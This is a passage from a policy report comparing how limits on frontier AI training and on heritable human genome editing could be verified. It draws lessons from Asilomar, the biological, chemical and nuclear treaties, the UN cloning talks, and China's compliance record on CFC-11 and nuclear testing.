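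Whether that is good enough depends on the cap. MIRI's draft treaty bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which 10,000 H100s working at full speed could complete in little more than a day. Two other proposals set the ban at 10²⁷ operations, which would take the same chips over three years. Satellites are therefore much more useful for checking a high cap, but a high cap allows far more capable models. MIRI's draft also requires monitoring for any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Clusters near that threshold are far too small to identify from space, so monitoring them would depend on registering and tracking chips.

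Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across several sites. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Governments could begin this immediately if the host country agreed. Chips could also report their locations by replying to servers in known places, since the response time shows the maximum distance between a chip and a server. This would be less intrusive, but it requires chips with better protection against tampering.

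### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are computing. One method resembles a financial audit. The operator logs every job, and inspectors rerun parts of some jobs on a separate computer that both governments trust to see whether the results match. They then add up the chip-hours the verified jobs used. The data centre passes if the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

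Inspectors' margin for error can be very small. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 hours of H100 time at full speed. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of them to rule out an undeclared run of this size. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for more than 99.6%.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks for activities that use thousands of chips over several months. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The three that rely on people are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. In principle, each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully built, and each could compensate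 if another failed. If each layer independently had a 30% chance of catching a violation, the three human layers together would catch 66% of violations and all six would catch 88%.

The human layers could start soon because they need no new technology. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Washington would probably gain less from them than Beijing. American AI employees already talk to reporters and sign open letters, while a Chinese engineer who exposed a state project would take a much greater risk.

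The technical layers are much less mature. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could evade them until researchers make substantial progress. No one has yet built the jointly trusted computers that the audit requires. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant monitoring device in under two years, then attach it to existing chips. They expect most other technical methods to need years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes hardware checks as feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

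The technical methods are worth developing because they could ease the conflict between openness and security. A monitoring device could examine a company's work and report only whether the company broke the rules, without revealing its model or data. Each government would still have to trust the device, and Chinese and American officials would suspect the security features in chips designed in the other country.

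A simpler option is to limit the connections between chips. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. The chips could still be used to run models for users, but they could not be used efficiently for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. This option could suit a deal in which China received chips for running models but agreed not to use them for training.

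A limit on what models can do would be harder to check than a limit on computing power. Inspectors would need proof that the model they tested was the one in use, and current tests cannot establish the full extent of a model's abilities. If a model's weights are published, inspectors also cannot monitor copies running on computers they do not know about.

### Checking research

MIRI's draft restricts research as well as computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to enforce limits on research, which it finds much harder to observe than large training runs.

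Limits on AI research are hard to check, partly because research often needs little equipment. About half of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, came from work that used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. MIRI's draft would leave clusters of that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could find them all. A rule on research is also harder to write than a limit on computation, which a treaty can state as a number of operations. To apply a research rule, an inspector would have to judge whether an experiment was likely to make AI more capable.

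Several factors make inspection easier. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers eventually need bigger and more visible tests. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance frontier AI, so an inspectorate could know who many of them are. If governments made the research a crime, most companies and investors would abandon it. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

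AI could weaken some of these advantages by taking over the research. A secret project would then need chips but few human experts, so fewer people could talk to inspectors or use a whistleblower scheme. Checks that depend on human witnesses may therefore become less useful each year.

To find secret projects, Scher would rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. At known laboratories, an AI system could read the code and alert inspectors only when it found a likely violation. Inspectors could also check large training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would make it harder for a secret team to use its discoveries on monitored chips.

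Such checks would let outsiders see some of the industry's most valuable secrets. Scher also warns that governments could misuse the checks to spy on citizens or suppress legitimate research. Limits on computing require far less surveillance of individuals, which is a good reason to start with them.

### Checking for edited children

Editing embryos requires microscopes, fine needles and incubators, which fertility clinics already own, and editing molecules, which many laboratories buy for work on plants, mice and human cells. Negotiators faced the same difficulty with germ weapons. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that early control efforts even considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce such weapons.

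Outsiders can also misread what they see. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite pictures and soil samples seemed to link it to banned weapons. Lewis treats the attack as a mistake and uses it to show how hard it is to check compliance from a distance without the other country's consent.

As Metzl recognised, testing a person for editing rarely works without a record of their genome from before any editing, because a T that a laboratory has substituted for a C looks the same as a natural T. The best substitute for that record is the parents' DNA. A child inherits its six billion DNA letters from its genetic parents, apart from roughly 70 new mutations. If a child has a well-known protective variant that neither genetic parent carries, the odds against a natural mutation at that exact place are tens of millions to one, so one such variant would be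 strong evidence of editing and two would be close to proof.

Embryo selection leaves no such sign, because every selected variant comes from the parents. The formula for choosing among ten embryos puts the selected child's polygenic score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average for that couple's embryos. About 6% of unselected children would score as high by chance, so one child would prove little. But if 20 selected children from different families averaged that much above expectation, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Inspectors could therefore detect a sizeable programme if they had DNA from whole families and knew roughly which score the clinics were using. Getting the DNA would be difficult because both governments treat their citizens' genetic data as a security matter and restrict its transfer abroad.

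Clinics would be a better place to start. Inspectors could compare records of eggs, embryos and transfers with the samples in storage, and interview embryologists separately. Trial registries, scientific papers and conference talks might offer leads. Parents and staff could provide much stronger evidence if they had somewhere safe to report it.

### How He Jiankui was exposed

The only real test of detection so far is the case of He Jiankui. On 25 November 2018 *MIT Technology Review* revealed that his team had been recruiting couples to create gene-edited babies. Its reporter, Antonio Regalado, had found documents in China's public clinical trial registry, where the team had listed the project earlier that month. Within hours the Associated Press, which had interviewed He Jiankui in advance, reported that gene-edited twins had been born, and he posted videos about them online.

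There is no public sign that regulators or intelligence agencies had noticed He Jiankui's work before it came to light. It became public because he wanted recognition and a journalist read a public registry. A secret state programme would be unlikely to register its trials or prepare videos about them.

The case also shows the limits of relying on informants. None of the American scientists who knew about the project in advance raised a public alarm. They had no international body they could report it to in confidence. In 2021, the World Health Organization's expert committee, on which Metzl sat, recommended creating a confidential reporting channel. A larger programme would have more potential informants, but a state could threaten them.

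### An AI inspector for biological weapons

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would take the lead in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention. An AI system "that everyone can trust" would check compliance (Fluegel, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, 2025). He also promised to meet other leaders about the project, according to NewsNation's *Trump announces AI project to enforce bioweapons rules* (2025).

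The offer was a surprise because Washington had opposed a verification system for the convention for more than two decades. But The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) points out that Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject and said little of substance. Fluegel advised the convention's members to use the political opening instead of analysing the details.

It is unclear how far the administration has taken the idea since then. The convention's members have been negotiating improvements through a working group. The group met in August 2026 and had only five negotiating days left to finish its report for a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists compliance and verification among the group's seven subjects. Delegates made progress on a system for following new science but remained divided over controls on the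 transfer of materials and technology.

AI could help inspectors search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for suspicious patterns. It could not get them into a laboratory, so Lewis's point about consent would still apply. In theory, an AI inspector could examine secret records and report only whether it had found a violation. Scher and Thiergart see value in this but think it depends on favourable advances in AI. Each government would also have to believe that the other had not tampered with the system. Even a successful system would not check for edited children unless governments agreed on a separate rule, because the convention concerns germ weapons.

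The table compares what inspectors could do for each technology.

| | Frontier AI | Heritable genome editing |
|---|---|---|
| Main thing to check | How many chips a country has and what they compute | Whether clinics transfer edited embryos |
| What outsiders can see | Most data centres above about 10 megawatts, unless someone hides them | Almost nothing |
| Telling allowed from forbidden work | Easiest for total computing, much harder for research or military use | Hard without clinic records or DNA from the family |
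| What inspections would expose | Commercial and military secrets | Patients' medical and genetic data |
| Methods available now | Chip counts, cameras, interviews, whistleblowers and spying | Clinic inspections, family DNA tests and informants |
| Methods that need more work | Secure chips, monitoring devices and jointly trusted computers | A confidential international reporting channel |
| Cost of missing a violation | Possibly a decisive shift in power within months | Harm to the children, but little change in national power for decades |

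## What earlier agreements on sensitive technology achieved

Inspections are only part of what makes an agreement work. In 1974 biologists around the world paused some of their own experiments, although nobody was checking. Syria, however, used chemical weapons after joining a treaty with some of the strictest inspection rules ever written. Advocates of limits on AI or genome editing often cite such cases as models. How well a case applies depends on who wanted the limit and what the participants had to give up.

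### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. By the summer of 1973 a team had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. Some of their colleagues feared that altered bacteria would escape from a laboratory and spread drug resistance or cancer-causing genes.

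In July 1974 *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the journal *Science* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to pieces of DNA that copy themselves inside cells. Other research in the field could continue. The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

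Many scientists protested, but all observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to resume the experiments. They invited lawyers and 16 journalists. Alex Capron, who attended, remembers that most participants were excited about getting back to work (WBHM, *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*). The scientists voted to restart the experiments under strict rules.

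The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued those rules in July 1976. Riskier experiments required a more secure laboratory and a weaker strain of bacteria. For one category, scientists had to use bacteria so weak that only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress considered legislation but passed none, and had little need to, because the NIH funded most of the research and could withhold the money.

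The pause lasted about seven months and covered a small part of the field. The people who proposed it were believable because they were among those most eager to do the experiments. They also had little to lose by waiting. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* notes that the new methods had no practical application yet. But a few weeks before the meeting, Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who had led the effort, learned to his horror that Stanford and another university had quietly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, thinks that if the news had come out in time, the scientists' rules would have looked like a way to get rich.

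The danger also turned out to be small. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg counted hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists will stop briefly for safety, but much weaker evidence that companies or governments would give up something valuable for years.

A new treaty seemed to have dealt with biological weapons, so the scientists at Asilomar did not discuss them. But Cobb reports that members of the friendly Soviet delegation were involved in a secret programme to make biological weapons.

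### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon ended the American germ-weapons programme in 1969, saying that such weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then led negotiations for the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Members may not develop, make or keep germs or toxins as weapons, but they may work with the same germs to make vaccines or for other peaceful purposes. The convention created no inspectorate. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

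Soviet leaders secretly ordered a new biological weapons programme in 1971, before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) reports that the programme eventually employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites. Many of the sites also made medicines or veterinary products, which gave them a legitimate purpose.

Moscow's reasons for doing this are not fully clear because the archives are still closed. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives the most detailed explanation, based on interviews with scientists from the programme. By the late 1960s some Soviet officers thought germ weapons were useless because the country now had a large nuclear arsenal. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov changed the leaders' minds. Soviet biology was far behind, so he and other scientists wanted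 money to bring genetic engineering into the country, and they got it by promising new weapons.

Distrust of the United States helped their case. Soviet intelligence officers told scientists that the United States was still developing germ weapons, and Zilinskas thinks some of the generals probably believed it. American agents had deepened the distrust in the late 1960s with a deception campaign that falsely suggested Washington had a secret programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" in their history of the Soviet effort.

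Outsiders took a long time to discover the Soviet violation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a plant in Sverdlovsk and killed about 70 people, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. The first senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. That September, Russia promised to let British and American visitors into its weapons facilities, but it never opened the military ones. Patrick and Barton (2024) report in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* that the US government believes Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes today.

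Better inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme sooner. Smithson points out that UN inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War forced the government to admit it had made germ weapons, despite its great efforts to hide them. But the Security Council imposed those inspections on a country that had just lost a war, and no great power would accept inspectors with the same authority.

From 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added on-site inspections. On 25 July 2001 the American delegate, Donald Mahley, rejected it. He argued that inspectors would have almost no chance of finding anything useful in a guilty country but could expose American companies' secrets and biodefence work. A country that was cheating could also leave a facility off its list of declared sites. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse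 Following U.S. Rejection*, quote an official close to the talks as saying that the United States was the only country not to support the protocol. Elisa Harris, a former Clinton adviser, wrote that the previous administration would have embraced it.

Mahley's concern about weak inspections was reasonable, since they can offer false comfort. The talks might also have failed without him, because some governments were using them to attack Western export controls. But Washington then went further. Brugger reported in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* that on the last day of a review conference in December 2001, Washington proposed ending the whole process, and the members suspended the meeting. China was not the obstacle to verification in this case.

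Members did not return seriously to verification until 2022, when they set up the present working group. By August 2026 they had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the group's draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to wonder whether to work instead through the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of germ weapons.

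More than fifty years after the agreement was signed, its members are still deciding how to discuss verification. Even complete success in December would not lead to inspections, because the compromise text on verification only sets out what future discussions should cover.

### The attempt to ban human cloning

France and Germany began the UN cloning talks in 2001 with a proposal to ban only reproductive cloning, which means making a baby who is a genetic copy of someone else. China and Britain supported that narrower ban, but the United States, Costa Rica and their allies also wanted to ban cloning for research.

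The American argument was partly practical. The US delegate told a United Nations committee that a ban on using cloned embryos for pregnancies would be hard to enforce once laboratories were legally making them. Supporters of the narrow ban replied that holding out for a broader one would waste the chance to outlaw cloned babies now. The same disagreement would come up in negotiating any treaty on heritable editing, because laboratories in China, Britain and the United States already edit embryos for research.

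Neither side in the UN's negotiations on a cloning treaty could win enough support, and on 6 November 2003 the legal committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the subject for two years. Iran had proposed the delay on behalf of Islamic states, according to the United Nations. The Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003) notes that 17 countries were absent, any one of which could have changed the result. The General Assembly then cut the delay to one year. Aschwanden's *UN to vote on cloning in one year, not two* reports that the United States and Costa Rica accepted this after apparently deciding that they lacked the votes for their own treaty.

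In 2004 Costa Rica proposed a ban on all human cloning, while Belgium proposed a ban on cloning babies that would let each country decide whether to allow cloning for research. Governments eventually gave up on a treaty, and on 8 March 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. It calls on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life (United Nations, 2005). A government that saw no such conflict in cloning for research could read this as permission. China and Britain voted against the declaration and continued to allow cloning for research.

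Nobody is known to have cloned a baby since the UN adopted its declaration on human cloning, but the declaration probably had little to do with that. Many countries have their own laws against human cloning, few people want a clone, and most cloned animal embryos die. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported that they had cloned monkeys, so the technical barrier is lower than it was when the UN voted.

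### The norm against heritable editing

Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach could settle the argument over heritable editing. In 1974 scientists had raised a safety problem themselves and proposed a solution before any organised opposition had formed. He expected commercial interests and nearly irreconcilable religious and ethical views to block a consensus on heritable editing.

The oldest international rule on genome editing is in the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, which bans inheritable changes to the human genome. Only about 30 countries have ratified it, all of them European. China, the United States, Britain and Germany are not parties to it. British officials thought the convention too strict, while many Germans thought it too lax.

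Scientists have tried to fill the gap with a series of summits. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Britain's Royal Society and the American national academies organised the first, in Washington in December 2015. The organisers concluded that it would be "irresponsible" to use heritable editing in the clinic until researchers had solved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to its use. Three years later He Jiankui announced the first edited babies on the eve of the second summit, in Hong Kong. The organisers condemned the work but also suggested that it was time to define a careful path towards clinical trials.

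Some scientists thought that sent the wrong message. In March 2019 eighteen researchers from seven countries, including Berg and several Chinese scientists, called for a moratorium of perhaps five years. They wanted governments to adopt it voluntarily. Afterwards, each country could set its own policy if it gave public notice and explained its reasons. No group of governments took up the plan.

In 2021 the World Health Organization's expert committee recommended research registers, ethical review, international cooperation and a confidential channel for reporting violations. The WHO cannot enforce these recommendations, and the United States left the organisation in January 2026. The third international summit on human genome editing, held in London in 2023, again judged heritable editing unacceptable "at this time". In May 2025 three organisations of gene-therapy researchers and companies,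 including the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, called for a ten-year international moratorium. These groups had a commercial reason to act, because a scandal over edited babies could damage the reputation of their treatments.

The norm has had some effect. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 of the 106 countries it covered banned pregnancies with edited embryos, and that none clearly allowed them. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov planned to edit embryos for couples who carried a gene for deafness. Russia's health ministry cited the WHO's position and called the idea premature, and Rebrikov is not known to have gone ahead. The three children in China remain the only publicly known births from edited embryos.

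But the scientists behind almost all these statements have said "not yet" rather than "never". Their strongest argument is that editing is unsafe, and that argument weakens with every improvement, such as Columbia's base-edited embryos. If the method became safe, the norm would depend on the broad public agreement that Berg thought unlikely.

### Stopping mirror-image organisms before they exist

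Biologists have recently tried to stop the development of mirror-image bacteria before anyone can build one. The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, while DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars. Chemists can make many of the opposite forms, and someone might eventually assemble them into a living bacterium.

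In December 2024 thirty-eight scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, unless new evidence showed it would be safe. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. If it escaped, it could infect people, animals and plants, and no one would know how to remove it. The scientists thought such an organism was at least ten years away.

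Several of them had wanted to make mirror cells, and Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards one before she stopped. As in 1974, the warning came from people giving up their own research. The limit they proposed was narrow and would let chemists go on making individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original meeting there. Unlike the original, this meeting had Chinese participants. According to Cobb, the participants could not agree on a single document, so they published 27 separate appeals, each supported by at least a tenth of those present. One concerned mirror life. The participants did not discuss editing human embryos.

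China's participation matters in this field because a laboratory in Hangzhou is among the leaders in making mirror-image molecules. In 2022 it reported a mirror-image version of a large enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, one of the parts a mirror cell would need. It should be easier to persuade the Chinese government to show restraint here than to slow AI, because a mirror bacterium would threaten Chinese and American people alike and give its builder no obvious advantage.

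There is no treaty on mirror life, and the limit is untested because no one could cross it today. Cobb argues that a technology should be debated before large financial interests form around it. The mirror-life campaign meets that condition, but such interests have already formed around frontier AI.

### Nuclear and chemical weapons

Nuclear weapons were already the world's most valued weapons when governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of it together because neither wanted more nuclear states, least of all among the other's allies. States that gave up the right to a bomb received help with nuclear energy, a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament, and some assurance that their neighbours would not arm either. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count members' nuclear material to check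 that none goes missing.

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Five had tested bombs before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and Israel had probably built one. India, Pakistan and North Korea built theirs later. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, while North Korea joined, cheated and announced its withdrawal in 2003.

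The treaty was only partly responsible for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. American protection gave Japan and West Germany less reason to want a bomb, and in the 1970s the United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to drop their weapons programmes. Inspectors also missed Iraq's secret programme until after the 1991 war, partly because they visited only the sites that Iraq had declared. Governments later agreed on a stronger system that allows inspectors into more places, though members can choose whether to accept it.

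China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964, early enough to count as a nuclear power under the treaty. The Soviet Union considered using force to limit China's arsenal. In 1969, during a border conflict, Soviet officials asked foreign contacts how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear installations, according to a CIA memorandum that Zilinskas quotes. The following year two senior Soviet figures told Americans that such an attack would eventually be necessary. The Soviet Union never carried it out. Its threats may have helped persuade China to open border talks, but China kept its nuclear weapons.

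The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further, because it required every member to disarm. Members declare their weapons and factories, inspectors watch the stocks being destroyed, and chemical companies accept routine visits. A government can also demand an inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory at short notice, although none has used that right. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The United States finished last, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline.

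By the 1990s the great powers had little use for chemical weapons. Zilinskas quotes a senior Soviet officer who called them a "secondary means" of fighting that had lost importance once nuclear weapons existed. Other countries had a commercial reason to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, because members may not sell certain chemicals to non-members. Nearly every state is now a member.

Some members have still cheated. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that its air force had used sarin again in 2017. According to the British government, Russian agents used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. Inspectors had certified less than six months earlier that Russia's declared stock was gone. The treaty removed arsenals large enough to fight a war, but it could not guarantee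 that governments hadn't kept small amounts for killing a few people.

### What the successes share

A limit seems more likely to hold when the technology has little military value, the rule is clear, countries gain something by joining, and people act early. The cases only partly support this list.

| Limit | Military value | Clear line? | Reward for joining | Early? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
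| 1974 pause | Low at the time | Yes | Scientists could write their own rules | Yes | Held until scientists ended it |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Disputed | No, the purpose of the work decides | Small | Only for genetic engineering | Massive Soviet violation |
| Cloning treaty | Low | Yes for babies, disputed for research | Small | Yes | No treaty |
| Norm against heritable editing | Low for decades | Yes | Small | Yes | Three known births |
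| Mirror-life campaign | Low, since the maker would also be in danger | Yes | Safety from a shared threat | Yes | Not yet tested |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Very high | Partly | Nuclear energy and restraint by neighbours | No | Few new nuclear states |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Low for nuclear powers | Mostly | Access to trade | No | Declared stocks destroyed, some later use |

The cloning talks should have succeeded by most of these standards, but they failed because of the dispute over research. This suggests that a treaty on heritable editing should cover only pregnancies and leave embryo research to each country. Such a treaty would change little at first, since neither China nor the United States now permits these pregnancies, but it would make it harder for either to drop its restrictions quietly.

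Early action looks less important than its supporters suggest. Governments abolished most chemical weapons after building huge stockpiles, once they had lost their value. By contrast, genetic engineering persuaded Soviet leaders that germ weapons, which their own officers had begun to dismiss, could become useful again. If editing the genome at hundreds of sites ever produced much more capable people, a government might similarly come to regret an early promise to restrict it.

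The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the hardest case to fit into a general pattern. It limited the spread of nuclear weapons even though they were enormously valuable, five countries already had them, and the equipment used to make them also makes reactor fuel. It worked as well as it did largely because the two strongest states wanted it and did not have to give up any of their own weapons. The United States and China could perhaps use the same approach to stop others from getting the most dangerous AI, as MIRI's draft treaty envisages. But China would be one of the powers enforcing that rule, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty tells us little about how to get China to limit itself.

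For that, the naval and missile agreements are closer models, because the leading powers accepted limits on weapons they prized. Those agreements limited battleships and missile launchers, which a rival could count from a distance. Chips in a large data centre come close to meeting that standard, but an AI model's abilities do not.

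## How China has behaved under international agreements

Many supporters of staying ahead of China expect it to break limits it has agreed to. If they are right, even a limit on something outsiders can count would be worth little. China has accepted enough limits since the 1980s to test that expectation.

| Agreement | China accepted it | Main obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | November 1984 | Not to develop, make or keep germ weapons, and to destroy any it had |
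| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | June 1991 | To stop making CFC gases by 2010 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | March 1992 | Not to help other states get nuclear weapons |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Signed September 1996, never ratified | Not to set off nuclear explosions of any size |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | April 1997 | To give up chemical weapons and admit inspectors |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | November 1998 | Not to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently |
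| Obama–Xi cyber pledge | September 2015 | Not to steal business secrets by hacking to help its companies |

### A banned gas from eastern China

CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol's fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories. China reported that it had shut the last of them in 2007, more than two years early.

CFC-11 stays in the air for about fifty years and spreads around the world, so its concentration should fall at a predictable rate if nobody makes more. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half since 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter.

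Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) traced much of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, using instruments on Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan that sampled the air many times a day. Readings jumped when the wind came from eastern China. The team used weather data to work out where the air had been and which pattern of emissions best explained the jumps. They found that eastern China had released about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40% to 60% of the global increase, and no station was well placed to locate the rest.

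Air samples cannot identify which factory released a gas, but when the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers in 2018, 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11. The Chinese government then inspected more than a thousand companies and closed some illegal plants. In 2020, a court in Zhejiang province jailed the head of a foam company. Officials said the amounts they found were far too small to explain the increase that foreign scientists had measured.

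The later measurements suggest that the inspectors had missed most of the illegal production. In 2021 Sunyoung Park and colleagues reported that annual emissions from eastern China had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes, to roughly 5,000 tonnes in 2019, no higher than before the rise. Worldwide annual emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. The crackdown may not explain all of the decline. Emissions of related chemicals had started to fall a year or two earlier, so some producers may have stopped before the scientists went public.

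No published evidence suggests that the central government ordered or wanted this production. Private firms used the chemical because it was cheaper, and Beijing lost little by stopping them. The case is good evidence that China will enforce a limit under those conditions once foreigners can prove a breach, but much weaker evidence that it would enforce one on something the government itself wants.

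### Nuclear exports and the last test

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of the five recognised nuclear powers, which allowed it to keep its weapons. It had helped Pakistan's bomb programme in the 1980s, before joining. In 1995, when China was a member, a Chinese state-owned company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The United States decided in May 1996 not to impose sanctions, saying it had no evidence that China's leaders had approved the sale. China promised to stop helping nuclear plants that were closed to international inspectors, and tightened its export rules the following year.

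Two months after that promise, on 29 July 1996, China conducted what it says was its last nuclear test. It signed the test ban on 24 September. *Holding the line* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper China Daily, presents the thirty years since then as evidence of China's "restraint, reliability, and responsibility".

China accepted a large disadvantage when it signed the nuclear test ban. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, puts China's total at 45 tests, against 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union. Chinese scientists also had cruder instruments, so they learned less from each explosion. China would gain more than the United States if testing resumed. Beijing rejects limits on the size of its arsenal partly because it is behind, but it agreed to a test ban that favoured the United States, although only after testing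 until the negotiations were almost finished.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not yet in force because only 35 of the 44 states that must ratify it have done so. China and the United States have signed but not ratified it, and the US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. Even so, a state that has signed a treaty has a duty not to undermine its purpose.

### The alleged test of June 2020

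American suspicions became public in 2019, when the State Department expressed concern about activity at Lop Nur, China's old test site in the north-western desert. It said China had "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the department's senior arms control official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had set off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations under the ban. A Chinese spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless" and an excuse for the United States to resume its own tests, as Trump had said in October 2025 it would.

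The public evidence comes from seismographs, which recorded two small shocks 12 seconds apart, apparently from around Lop Nur. SWP reports an American estimate that the signal matches an explosion equal to 10 tons of TNT. DiNanno said China had muffled the blast by placing the device in a large underground cavity. In hard rock, a cavity can reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, so the true yield would be 200 to 400 tons. SWP considers that too powerful for the non-nuclear experiments the treaty allows. The second shock could have been the cavity collapsing.

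But the larger figure already assumes the blast took place in the cavity. Without one, the signal would correspond to a blast of about 10 tons, which ordinary explosives could produce. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could not rule out an earthquake. Robert Floyd, head of the test-ban organisation in Vienna, said its network detects nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more, and that its data alone were not enough to determine what caused these two events. The Japanese institute JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) adds that nobody had announced finding radioactive traces, which would be direct proof. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) reports that no other government had confirmed the claim by mid-February.

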